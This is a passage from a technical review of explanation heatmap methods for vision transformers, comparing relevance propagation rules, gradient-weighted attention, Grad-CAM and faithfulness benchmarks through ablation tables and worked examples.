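Their method was the best on all three measures at the time, though its lead over rollout in the deletion tests was small. When they explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, their score for erasing the most relevant pixels improved from 17.03 to 16.04 (lower is better). Plain LRP's score barely changed, from 41.94 to 41.93, and they report that its heatmaps look much the same whichever class they explain.

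They also tested versions of the method with parts missing:

| Version | Most relevant erased first | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 61.95 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 18.23 | 59.88 |
| Last block only | 18.01 | 59.93 |
| One block near the input only | 27.33 | 39.06 |

Combining the layers accounts for little of the improvement. The last block alone scored 18.01, against 34.06 for Grad-CAM, which also used only the last attention map. The relevance of that map without any gradients scored 19.64, so gradients and the other 11 blocks together improved the score by less than three points. Grad-CAM did worse than the plain attention weights, which suggests that its averaged gradients made its score worse here. Giving each position its own weight seems to matter most.

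The table doesn't show whether LRP was necessary, however. That would take a version that multiplies gradients by the attention weights themselves.

### Problems with the comparison

Chefer and colleagues used the version of Grad-CAM that they found to work best, and Wall and colleagues point out that the comparison covers only this version. Grad-CAM did better in a similar deletion test by Bousselham and colleagues (26.9), although differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

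Other CAM-style methods can do much better. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) introduced a gradient-based method for ViTs. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports that this method scored 0.161 in a deletion test on ImageNet (lower is better), compared with 0.174 for an LRP method and 0.205 for rollout. Grad-CAM's weak result in the original comparison therefore isn't evidence against gradient-weighted maps in general.

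Segmentation overlap measures localisation. Rollout scored almost 15 points higher than Grad-CAM on it, even though rollout's map ignores the class. This is possible because a map doesn't need to be class-specific to locate the one prominent object in an image. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a heatmap should cover the whole object or only the few places that determined the label. They also noticed that, on film reviews, one LRP variant benefited from highlighting both positive and negative words because the human annotators had marked complete sentences.

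The deletion results are closer to a test of faithfulness, but they have problems too. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that on common deletion measures, random heatmaps could match or beat several established methods, including that of Chefer and colleagues. In one photograph of a bird, erasing the top 30% of pixels destroyed the network's confidence whether the order came from their method, from raw attention or from random numbers, so the remaining deletions could provide no information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine kinds of replacement pixels on a ViT and concluded that deletion depends too much on the choice of replacement to be reliable.

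### A simpler version without LRP

The missing test came in a follow-up. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance of each attention map with the attention map itself:

$$\bar A^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{\ell,h}\odot A^{\ell,h}\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{\ell} R.$$

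$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. In the three-token network, attention times gradient is 0.2, 2.0 and −0.6, which is exactly what each token contributed through the head. The ReLU now removes patch 2, as intended. The simpler formula gives negative values the correct sign, but the ReLU still discards them, and they are needed to explain a regression network's output.

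On ViT-Base, dropping LRP made almost no difference. Erasing the most relevant pixels first gave a score of 17.32 instead of 17.03 (slightly worse), and erasing the least relevant first gave 54.61 instead of 54.16 (slightly better). Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary. The relevance scores helped in the first ablation, but multiplying attention by its own gradient at each position works about as well.

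Wu and colleagues tested both versions independently. They divided each image into ten groups of pixels by heatmap score and replaced one group at a time, so that earlier deletions couldn't affect later ones. Their measure rewards a heatmap when a group with a higher score has a larger effect on the network's confidence, and it gives more weight to pairs of groups whose scores are far apart. It runs from −1 to 1, and a random map should score about 0. These are the averages for three ViTs on ImageNet:

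| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain LRP | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.18 |
| Attention, all layers (rollout) | 0.25 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 0.38 |
| Original method with LRP | 0.39 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers (simplified method) | 0.46 |

Adding gradients helped about twice as much as combining layers, or more. The simplified method beat the original whether Wu and colleagues used five, ten or 20 groups. Their Grad-CAM score has the same limitation as before, because they copied Chefer and colleagues' version. The measure also depends on the size of the heatmap values, so squaring every value in a map could change its score without changing the ranking of the pixels.

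The follow-up's main purpose was to handle cross-attention, in which tokens of one kind draw on tokens of another, such as words on image patches. For text tokens $t$ and image tokens $i$, a separate matrix $R^{ti}$ records how relevant each patch is to each word. It starts at zero, because the words contain no image information before the first cross-attention step. Each such step then updates it:

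$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\,\bar A^{ti}\,\bar R^{ii}.$$

The outer matrices account for earlier mixing among the words and among the patches. Multiplying by gradients tends to make their other entries small compared with those on the diagonal, so the method first rescales the part that came from attention to make each row of that part sum to 1. A second rule updates the relations among the words, since a patch that one word attends to may contain information from another word.

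Chefer and colleagues tested these rules with 10,000 questions on LXMERT, a network that answers questions about images. Removing the most relevant image regions first gave an area of 51.10 for these rules, 52.75 for the original method and 59.21 for Grad-CAM. Adding LRP back left the area at 51.10. The differences look small partly because the network can still get many answers right from the question alone.

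The improvement was larger with DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects. The researchers turned the heatmaps into object outlines and scored them by average precision, which was 13.1 for the new method, 7.2 for the original and 2.3 for Grad-CAM. For these figures, they lowered the required overlap with the true outline from 50% to 20% and left out small objects. The original method also had no rule for cross-attention, so they improvised one using only the last cross-attention map.

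The simplified method is popular largely because it is easy to use. LRP needs its own backward rule for every layer, so a new architecture requires new code. The simplified method needs only the attention maps and their gradients, which users can record with a few short additions to an existing program. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, describes it as suitable for any transformer-based architecture. The original version is still a common baseline. For example, *DAVE* (2026), a newer attribution method for ViTs, compares against it and follows its deletion protocol.

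## Later propagation rules and whether they are more faithful

The simplified method of Chefer and colleagues doesn't use relevance propagation, but its maps leave out negative evidence and don't add up to the output. Other researchers have kept propagation and tried to fix it step by step. Most of them aim for conservation, which means that the heatmap's shares add up to the output, and assume that this will also make the heatmap more faithful.

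### Layer normalisation can cancel the relevance

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons why gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. A token with four entries, 8, 2, 2 and 0, is enough to show the problem with normalisation. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is also 3, so the first entry becomes $(8-3)/3 = 5/3$ after normalisation. Suppose the output is three times that number, or 5. Three ways of dividing the 5 among the original entries give:

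| Rule | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with the standard deviation held constant | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Relevance copied straight across | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Normalisation removes a token's overall scale, so gradient times input sums to zero, as with CDAM on unnormalised tokens. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that this happens for any token, apart from a negligible remainder. In a standard ViT, every path to the output passes through a final normalisation, so the total can vanish before the propagation reaches any attention layer.

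The remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a fixed number during the backward pass. In the example, the output is then the first entry minus the mean. Its gradients are 0.75 for the first entry and −0.25 for the others, and the products add up to 5. The forward pass stays the same, so the network's prediction doesn't change.

The last row of the table shows the rule in AttnLRP, a method described below. This rule copies the relevance of each normalised entry to the same entry before normalisation. It also conserves the output, but it does not account for how the second and third entries raised the mean and so lowered the result. Two rules can therefore conserve the output and still attribute it differently.

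This fault matters a lot in practice. Mehri and colleagues corrected several parts of the backward pass in EVA2-S, a small vision transformer, and then undid the corrections one at a time. They measured a deletion score, which is higher when removing the top-scoring regions reduces the network's accuracy more. The score was 71.7 with all the corrections and 48.0 with none. Undoing only the layer normalisation correction lowered it to 49.9, while undoing only the attention correction lowered it to 65.2.

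### Splitting relevance inside attention

Chefer and colleagues found that multiplying attention weights by value vectors doubles the total relevance. Halving each factor's share or holding one factor fixed restores the total.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, chose halving. Half of the relevance goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. The second half then has to pass back through the softmax. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ before the softmax and $A_i$ the resulting attention weight, the score receives

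$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_j R(A_j)\Big).$$

Achtibat and colleagues' rule for the softmax step doesn't pass on all the relevance. They justify this by pointing out that a softmax gives equal weights even when every score is zero. They treat this default as a hidden bias that absorbs some of the relevance. Earlier rules forced the total relevance to stay the same through this step, but Achtibat and colleagues found that this could make the calculation numerically unstable.

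*XAI for Transformers* and LibraGrad instead hold the attention weights fixed and send all the relevance through the value vectors. This value-only rule, often called CP-LRP, conserves the output but leaves out why a token attended where it did.

Suppose the class token attends only to patch A, with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 10, and patch B, with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0. The output is 9. The value-only rule gives 9 to A and 0 to B, which add up to the output. If B were masked out, all the attention would go to A and the output would rise to 10. The rule can't show that B lowered the output by 1.

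AttnLRP can show it, but not reliably. When scores of about 2.2 and 0 produce the weights 0.9 and 0.1, AttnLRP assigns 4.5 to A's value vector, 0.99 to A's score and 0 to B's score, and the remaining 3.51 goes to the hidden bias. If we add 1 to both scores, the softmax weights and the network's behavior stay the same, but AttnLRP now assigns 1.44 to A's score and −0.45 to B's. Real networks can contain such a constant, because a bias in the layer that computes the keys adds the same amount to every score in a given token's softmax.

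For the linear layers of a ViT, Achtibat and colleagues recommend the γ rule, which gives positive weights more influence. Without this rule, they found that heatmaps for ViTs were noisy, while those for language models had no visible noise. An AttnLRP heatmap for an image therefore also depends on the choice of γ.

### The same repairs applied to Grad-CAM

LibraGrad changes the gradients that other methods use to make heatmaps, so it works with any gradient-based method but doesn't produce heatmaps itself. As well as the attention weights and the standard deviations, it holds constant the gate in activation functions such as GELU. Where a network multiplies two branches of the same layer, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each.

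The corrected gradients describe how the output would change with the attention weights, scales and gates held fixed at their values for this image. This is no longer a measure of sensitivity and is closer to measuring each token's contribution.

Mehri and colleagues tested the corrections on seven transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet images for deletion and 5,000 for overlap with object outlines. Higher is better in every column:

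| Method | Deletion, original | Deletion, corrected | Overlap, original | Overlap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, combined over layers | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 | 48.5 | 65.1 |
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Simplified method of Chefer and colleagues | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

FullGrad+ adds up gradient times activation from every layer and includes the bias terms. Random maps scored 25.4 for deletion and 38.3 for overlap. The simplified method ran on only six of the seven networks, because the other has no class token.

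HiResCAM gained more from the corrections than Grad-CAM did, which makes sense because Grad-CAM's averaging discards part of the improvement. On the large ViT-L, the corrections raised HiResCAM's deletion score from 25.7, worse than the 29.5 of a random map, to 49.0.

The paper's tables contain exceptions to the improvement it describes as universal. On DeiT3-H, the corrections lowered Grad-CAM's overlap from 60.3 to 46.7, although they raised its deletion score from 44.5 to 48.7. On a set of medical X-rays, they lowered the deletion score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6.

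AttnLRP did less well here than its design might suggest. Its deletion score averaged 44.9, ranging from 63.5 on EVA2-S to 21.8 on FlexiViT-L, where a random map scored 19.2. Some of this variation may come from the choice of γ, since a value that suits one network may not suit another.

### Relevance that goes to position encodings

Before the first layer, a ViT adds a position embedding to each patch's own vector. AttnLRP assigns relevance to the sum but then reads off only the patch's part. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that the rest is lost, so the heatmap no longer adds up to the output. They divide the relevance in proportion to the two parts:

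$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i}\,R(z_i), \qquad R(E_i) = \frac{E_i}{P_i + E_i}\,R(z_i).$$

Here $E_i$ is an entry of the patch's vector, $P_i$ is the matching entry of the position embedding, and $R(z_i)$ is the relevance of their sum. If $E_i$ is 3, $P_i$ is 1 and $R(z_i)$ is 8, the patch gets 6 of that relevance and the position gets 2. Some newer networks instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these, the method collects relevance from the queries and keys of each layer separately.

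They tested three sizes of DeiT, a family of ViTs, by erasing patches and measuring the area under the accuracy curve for the predicted class:

| Network | Least relevant first (higher is better): AttnLRP | With positions | Most relevant first (lower is better): AttnLRP | With positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Small | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Tiny | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

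Adding positions consistently improved the results when the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant patches were removed first, it made the results worse in the three comparisons that explained the predicted class, by at most about 1.2 points, but not in the three that explained the correct class. Adding positions also slightly improved overlap with object outlines for all three networks.

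The meaning of the extra relevance on a heatmap is less clear. A learned position embedding is the same for every image, so its relevance reflects a patch's location rather than its content. Erasing the patch's pixels leaves the embedding in place, so these tests can't directly check the embedding's relevance. Bakish and colleagues found that position relevance spreads over whole objects, while AttnLRP picks out scattered patches. A more evenly spread map could score better when the least relevant patches are removed first simply because more of the object stays visible.

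The final map doesn't conserve the output either. The method restores the missing relevance but then discards the negative values in both parts before adding them.

### Transformers with other designs

Many newer vision transformers differ from the original ViT. Swin limits attention to small windows and merges neighbouring tokens as it goes, PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values, and EfficientViT has no softmax. AttnLRP has no rules for some of these steps. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, argue that such designs mostly rearrange four kinds of operation, each of which needs only one rule:

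- Linear maps divide relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, using the γ rule.
- Products of two quantities that depend on the image hold one factor fixed, as in the value-only rule.
- Normalisation steps and gates hold the scale or the gate fixed.
- Rearrangements, such as shifting a window, just move the relevance with the tokens.

Merging four neighbouring tokens, for example, is a linear map that joins their vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. If every step conserves relevance, the whole network does too.

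Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with AttnLRP, using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. They recorded how often the heatmap's highest point fell on the object, and divided the sum of the map by the class score, so that 1 would be exact:

| Network | AttnLRP: on object | AttnLRP: sum | HiLRP: on object | HiLRP: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 98% | 3.08 | 96% | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 80% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.38 |
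| EfficientViT-B1 | 84% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 93% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 89% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.16 |

The AttnLRP maps located the objects well even when their values summed to zero, so checking only localisation would have missed the fault. The fault can also arise when a software library defines its own version of layer normalisation and the corrected rule is not applied to it. A single such layer is enough to bring the total to zero, so HiLRP's code stops if it finds an uncorrected normalisation step.

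However, HiLRP's own relevance sums are well below 1. Nishankar and colleagues prove conservation only for tokens, not pixels, and only up to bias and stabilising terms. Much of the relevance disappears in the first layers, where it passes from tokens to pixels. On EfficientViT-B1, the heatmap is supposed to divide up the class score but accounts for only 13% of it. On EfficientViT-B2, the total also depends on γ, which the theory doesn't determine.

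They also compared heatmaps with estimated Shapley values for regions of 50 images. HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on Swin, 0.53 on PVT and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, while Grad-CAM's was 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08. Only the difference on EfficientViT is too large to be noise. Agreement with Shapley values is better evidence of faithfulness than localisation is, but the comparison leaves out AttnLRP, so we can't tell whether restoring the total brought the maps closer to the Shapley values.

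*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) gives rules for the basic operations that software uses to build every network, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its method, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for images, text and sound.

The main obstacle was that software stores only what it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't keep their values. Relevance propagation needs those values to divide the relevance between the terms. DynamicLRP postpones the division at such a step, continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones, then completes the postponed steps.

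When two terms $a$ and $b$ are added, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting the relevance in proportion to their absolute values, so that $a$ receives $|a|/(|a|+|b|)$ of the total. This prevents relevance from exploding in residual connections but, like Chefer and colleagues' normalisation, it can give positive relevance to a branch that reduced the output.

On a ViT, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in a test that measures the gap between erasing the least and the most relevant patches first. Both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for gradient times input. (The paper's text and tables give different image sets for this test.) The tie is mainly a check that the software works, since Lee and Millan Arias chose settings to imitate AttnLRP. For this run they also skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the last multiplication in each attention step,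 so the result doesn't support AttnLRP's softmax rule. DynamicLRP covers nearly every operation, which is useful for anyone with an unusual network, but having a rule for each step doesn't show that the rules are right.

### Removing the patch pattern

Pixel-level heatmaps for ViTs often show a faint grid along the patch borders. *DAVE* tries to remove it in two stages. It first writes each layer as a matrix that depends on the image, multiplied by the layer's input, $F(X) = L(X)X$. The derivative of this product has one term for the change in the input with the matrix fixed, and another for the change in the matrix. DAVE keeps only the first term, so it holds attention weights, scales and gates constant, as LibraGrad does.

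The second stage repeats the calculation on 50 copies of the image, each with a little noise added and rotated by up to 20 degrees. It then turns each result back and averages them. The patch grid doesn't rotate with the image, so it lies at a different angle in each turned-back result and averaging blurs it out, while patterns that rotate with the object remain. The heatmap is this average multiplied by the image.

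DAVE located objects better than AttnLRP on all four networks tested. On ViT-B, 60.2% of DAVE's heatmaps passed a pointing test, compared with 58.4% of AttnLRP's. On DeiT-III, the figures were 65.8% and 53.8%. Chefer and colleagues' original method placed slightly more of its heatmap inside a box around the object on ViT-B, with 80.8% compared with DAVE's 78.6%. In a deletion test that removed the least important pixels first, DAVE kept the class probability most stable on both networks shown.

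A cleaner map isn't always more faithful, though. *DAVE* acknowledges that the grid-like components contribute to the network's behaviour, but removes them because they vary little between images and so explain little about any one prediction. If the network responds more strongly to a feature in the middle of a patch than at its edge, however, a faithful pixel-level map should show that. Averaging over rotated copies of an image also explains the network's typical response to similar images instead of its response to the original. The competing methods ran at their default settings, so it is unclear how much AttnLRP would have gained from the same averaging.

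### Conservation without faithfulness

A heatmap's values can add up to the right total even when the individual values are wrong, as Respond-CAM's did in the 2 by 2 example. In the extreme case, you could divide a class score of 9.8 evenly among the 196 patches, giving each 0.05, regardless of the image or the network.

The LibraGrad results show the same thing with real methods. With the corrections, FullGrad accounted for the outputs of all seven networks with an error of 0.0, compared with 11.0 without them. But FullGrad+ did best in the deletion tests, and its total is many times too large because it adds a complete set of shares from every layer.

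Gradient times input with corrected gradients also conserves the output, apart from the bias terms. On the six networks that allow the comparison, its average deletion score was 44.1. This was worse than the 48.7 scored by the original version of Chefer and colleagues' simplified method, which discards negative values and is not designed to conserve the output. Part of the difference may come from resolution, because single pixels give noisier maps than whole patches.

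HiLRP's tests on the original ViT-B support the same conclusion. In an ablation, the value-only rule kept 82% of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29%. But the highest point of AttnLRP's map fell on the object in 78% of images, against 70% for HiLRP with the value-only rule. Keeping more of the relevance therefore didn't improve localisation, though a localisation test can't show that AttnLRP was more faithful.

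Conservation is useful because it gives the values a unit and because a total that is far off can reveal a broken implementation, as it did on PVT and EfficientViT.

### Comparing relevance with leaving inputs out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests propagation rules against a simpler standard, leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and records how much the output falls. Two networks that compute the same function always get the same leave-one-out scores.

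AttnLRP fails this requirement because it splits each product equally between its two factors. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, AttnLRP gives 12 to the 4 and divides the other 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. The shares of 2, 3 and 4 are then 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies 3 and 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6.

Leave-one-out gives each number a score of 24, because removing any one of them makes the product zero. These scores add up to 72, so a method whose scores must add up to the output, 24, cannot match them. The Shapley value meets this requirement by giving each number 8. The problem with AttnLRP's scores is therefore that they depend on the order of multiplication, not that they differ from 24.

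To test this in a trained network, You and colleagues used small images of handwritten digits and an attention layer without a softmax, in which the order of multiplication doesn't affect the output. They built two versions with the same weights but different multiplication orders. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two versions correlated at 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so passing the consistency test evidently doesn't make a method accurate. A standard ViT has a softmax between the two multiplications, so the same reordering isn't possible there.

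The second part of the study examines the softmax rule, in which You et al. suspect two errors. When all the scores are equal, the softmax still spreads attention evenly, and the rule assigns relevance according to this default even if the inputs had no effect. When the scores are large but similar, the effect of a small change is a poor guide to the effect of removing an input.

They compared AttnLRP with the value-only rule on BERT, a 12-layer language model, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and complete reviews (IMDB). The last column is the gap between removing the least and the most relevant words first, where higher is better:

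| Text | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Sentences | Value-only rule | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Sentences | Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 |
| Complete reviews | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Complete reviews | Value-only rule | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Complete reviews | Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 3.14 |

On single sentences, the value-only rule agreed much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, and most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP did slightly better in the deletion test, so the two tests rank the rules' faithfulness differently. On complete reviews, the value-only rule's advantage in agreement with leave-one-out almost vanished.

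Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard when inputs overlap in meaning. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", removing either one may barely change the model's output, so both look unimportant. That could explain why leave-one-out did so much worse than both LRP rules in the deletion test on complete reviews.

This limits how far the language results apply to images. Neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object, so an image is probably more like a long review than a short sentence. On the long reviews, there was almost no difference between the rules. ViT heatmaps also need the γ rule to control noise, which could change the comparison.

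The direct evidence from vision is mixed. In Mehri and colleagues' deletion tests, the method from *XAI for Transformers*, which uses the value-only rule, averaged 39.8, compared with 44.9 for AttnLRP. It scored much higher than AttnLRP on DeiT3-H (56.3 against 40.7) but much lower on EVA2-S (48.0 against 63.5). Yet fixing the attention weights clearly helped FullGrad+ on EVA2-S. Which rule is better seems to depend on the network and on the rest of the method.

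### Adding learned features to attention maps

Some researchers have tried to improve faithfulness without a conservation rule. Šula's thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), starts from Chefer and colleagues' simplified method and adjusts its attention maps with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each token from a small number of features. These features are often easier to interpret than the token's own entries. For every patch, the method multiplies each feature's strength by its effect on the class score and adds up the products. The total determines how much to strengthen or weaken the attention to that patch.

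Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, using two ViTs. Scores improved by 10.5% to 34.8% on SaCo, the measure by Wu and colleagues that compares groups of pixels, by 9.7% to 43.0% on faithfulness correlation, and by 1.8% to 10.8% on a deletion test. The improvement was statistically significant on all three measures for one dataset and on two of the three for the others.

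These are relative gains, so a large percentage can be a small change in a low score, particularly for faithfulness correlation. Nishankar and colleagues calculated this measure for 118 combinations of network and method, and every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09. Averages this close to zero give little help in deciding which heatmap to trust. Nishankar and colleagues dismiss the measure as noise because scores for single images varied by about 0.23, but that goes too far, since an average over 100 images varies only about a tenth as much. The gains on SaCo and in the deletion test are more convincing, though the deletion gain is modest.

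How much the sparse autoencoder adds is also unclear. The supplement to a workshop version, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026), shows that the sum over features equals the gradient multiplied by the rebuilt token. Multiplying the gradient by the original token would need no autoencoder, and the two scores differ only because the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the token exactly. For patch tokens entering the last layer of a standard ViT, layer normalisation makes the product with the original token zero, so any score there would come entirely from the autoencoder's errors.

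## The same heatmap methods compared on CNNs and transformers

Most comparisons of heatmap methods come from papers that introduce a new method, and each paper uses its own networks, images and scores. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark that keeps these choices fixed. They ran 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and always explaining the class the network predicted.

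The networks are one CNN (ResNet-50), the original ViT-B/16, and six newer transformers. They range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so a difference between two networks may come from size as well as design. Six of the methods use gradients at the pixels, and three alter parts of the image and record the network's output. The others are Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and two methods that were run only on ViT-B/16, attention rollout and AttnLRP.

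For Grad-CAM, the researchers used the pytorch-grad-cam library and didn't search for the best layer. On ViT-B/16, they used the library's usual layer, the normalised tokens that enter the last attention step. On the other seven networks, they used the final grid of features. Swin-B, like ResNet-50, averages this grid and then applies a linear layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging step changes nothing for either network.

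### Localisation on eight networks

The benchmark has two localisation scores. The pointing score is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random point would land inside about 60% of the time. The stricter outline score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the object's exact outline, and a random map would get 0.18.

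The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which adds noise to the image many times and records how much the gradient at each pixel varies.

| Network | How it mixes positions | Grad-CAM: pointing | VarGrad: pointing | Grad-CAM: outline | VarGrad: outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention over the whole image | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
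| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a shrunken grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention in blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

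Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is still a strong, fast choice for locating objects with transformers, except those with linear attention. A Grad-CAM heatmap took 27 milliseconds on average, while covering the image piece by piece took 11 seconds. Their warning that Grad-CAM's lead largely disappears under the outline score seems too harsh, because Grad-CAM still leads clearly on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. But they didn't calculate outline scores for AttnLRP or rollout, so those methods can be compared with Grad-CAM only on the more lenient pointing score. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP had a pointing score of 0.83 and rollout 0.64, which is barely better than chance.

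The researchers ranked the methods on each network and correlated the rankings to see whether they carry over between networks. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

These figures may understate how well the rankings carry over. They use the pointing score, and eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so the order of those eight is close to arbitrary. The scores may also be noisier than they look, because all 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images rather than the 1,000 the paper reports. With 50 images, a gap of five points could easily be chance. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT also appears in the outline scores, so it doesn't depend on the pointing scores alone.

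### Faithfulness and stability

The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness. On one of its two measures, faithfulness correlation, the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). The other measure removes 448 pixels at a time and correlates the change in the output with the heatmap values of those pixels. The differences on this measure were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

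On this second measure, Grad-CAM ranked third of 11 methods on EfficientViT-B2, although its pointing score there was the lowest. It ranked eighth on MaxViT-S, although the highest point of its heatmap always fell inside the box. The measure is too noisy to show that Grad-CAM is faithful on EfficientViT, but these results don't support choosing a method by localisation alone.

The stability results depend on the implementation of Grad-CAM. The researchers changed each image slightly and measured how much the heatmap changed, so lower scores are better. Grad-CAM averaged 1.94 on ViT-B/16 and 0.27 on ResNet-50, which suggests it is much less stable on the transformer. But when they ran their own short implementation on 100 images, reading the same layer, ViT-B/16 also averaged 0.27.

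Grad-CAM++ was unstable on ViT-B/16 with either program. Its formula for weighting each position divides by a number that can come close to zero. In the rerun, its median score on ViT-B/16 was 2.03, but one image scored 523. On MaxViT-S, it produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

### Why linear attention breaks Grad-CAM

In ordinary attention, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ grows exponentially with the match between its query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$. EfficientViT replaces the exponential with a simple product. Writing $\rho$ for the ReLU and treating queries, keys and values as row vectors, position $i$ receives

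$$o_i = \frac{\rho(q_i)\,\sum_j \rho(k_j)^\top v_j}{\rho(q_i)\,\sum_j \rho(k_j)^\top}.$$

The two sums are the same for every position, so the network computes them only once. This saves a lot of computation on large images, but it makes attention less selective. If two tokens have match scores of 4 and 2, the exponential gives the first about 7.4 times as much weight as the second, while the product gives it only twice as much. Different positions therefore tend to receive similar mixtures of the whole image.

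Nishankar and colleagues measured how much the strength of the final features varied across the grid in 20 images. It varied about half as much in EfficientViT as in Swin-B (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56). They argue that every position in EfficientViT draws on the whole image, so Grad-CAM's peak no longer marks where the evidence came from.

Drawing on the whole image can't be enough to cause the failure, because ViT-B/16 does that too and Grad-CAM located objects well there. The flat features are a more convincing cause. But EfficientViT also applies another convolution and a small fully connected network after the grid used for the heatmap, so Grad-CAM's averaging is only approximate there, unlike on Swin-B. Running HiResCAM on the same grid would help separate these explanations.

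The networks do seem to use the object. When the researchers covered parts of the image, the most important part lay inside the box in 96% of images for EfficientViT-B1 and 88% for EfficientViT-B2. The problem is therefore more likely to be Grad-CAM than networks that rely on the background. In the HiLRP experiments, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for EfficientViT-B2 also had almost no correlation with Shapley values.

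### Why Grad-CAM did badly on ViTs in earlier tests

Grad-CAM did much worse than rollout on a ViT in the 2021 comparison by Chefer and colleagues, but much better in the 2026 benchmark. These results don't contradict each other, because Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last attention map, while the benchmark applied it to token features.

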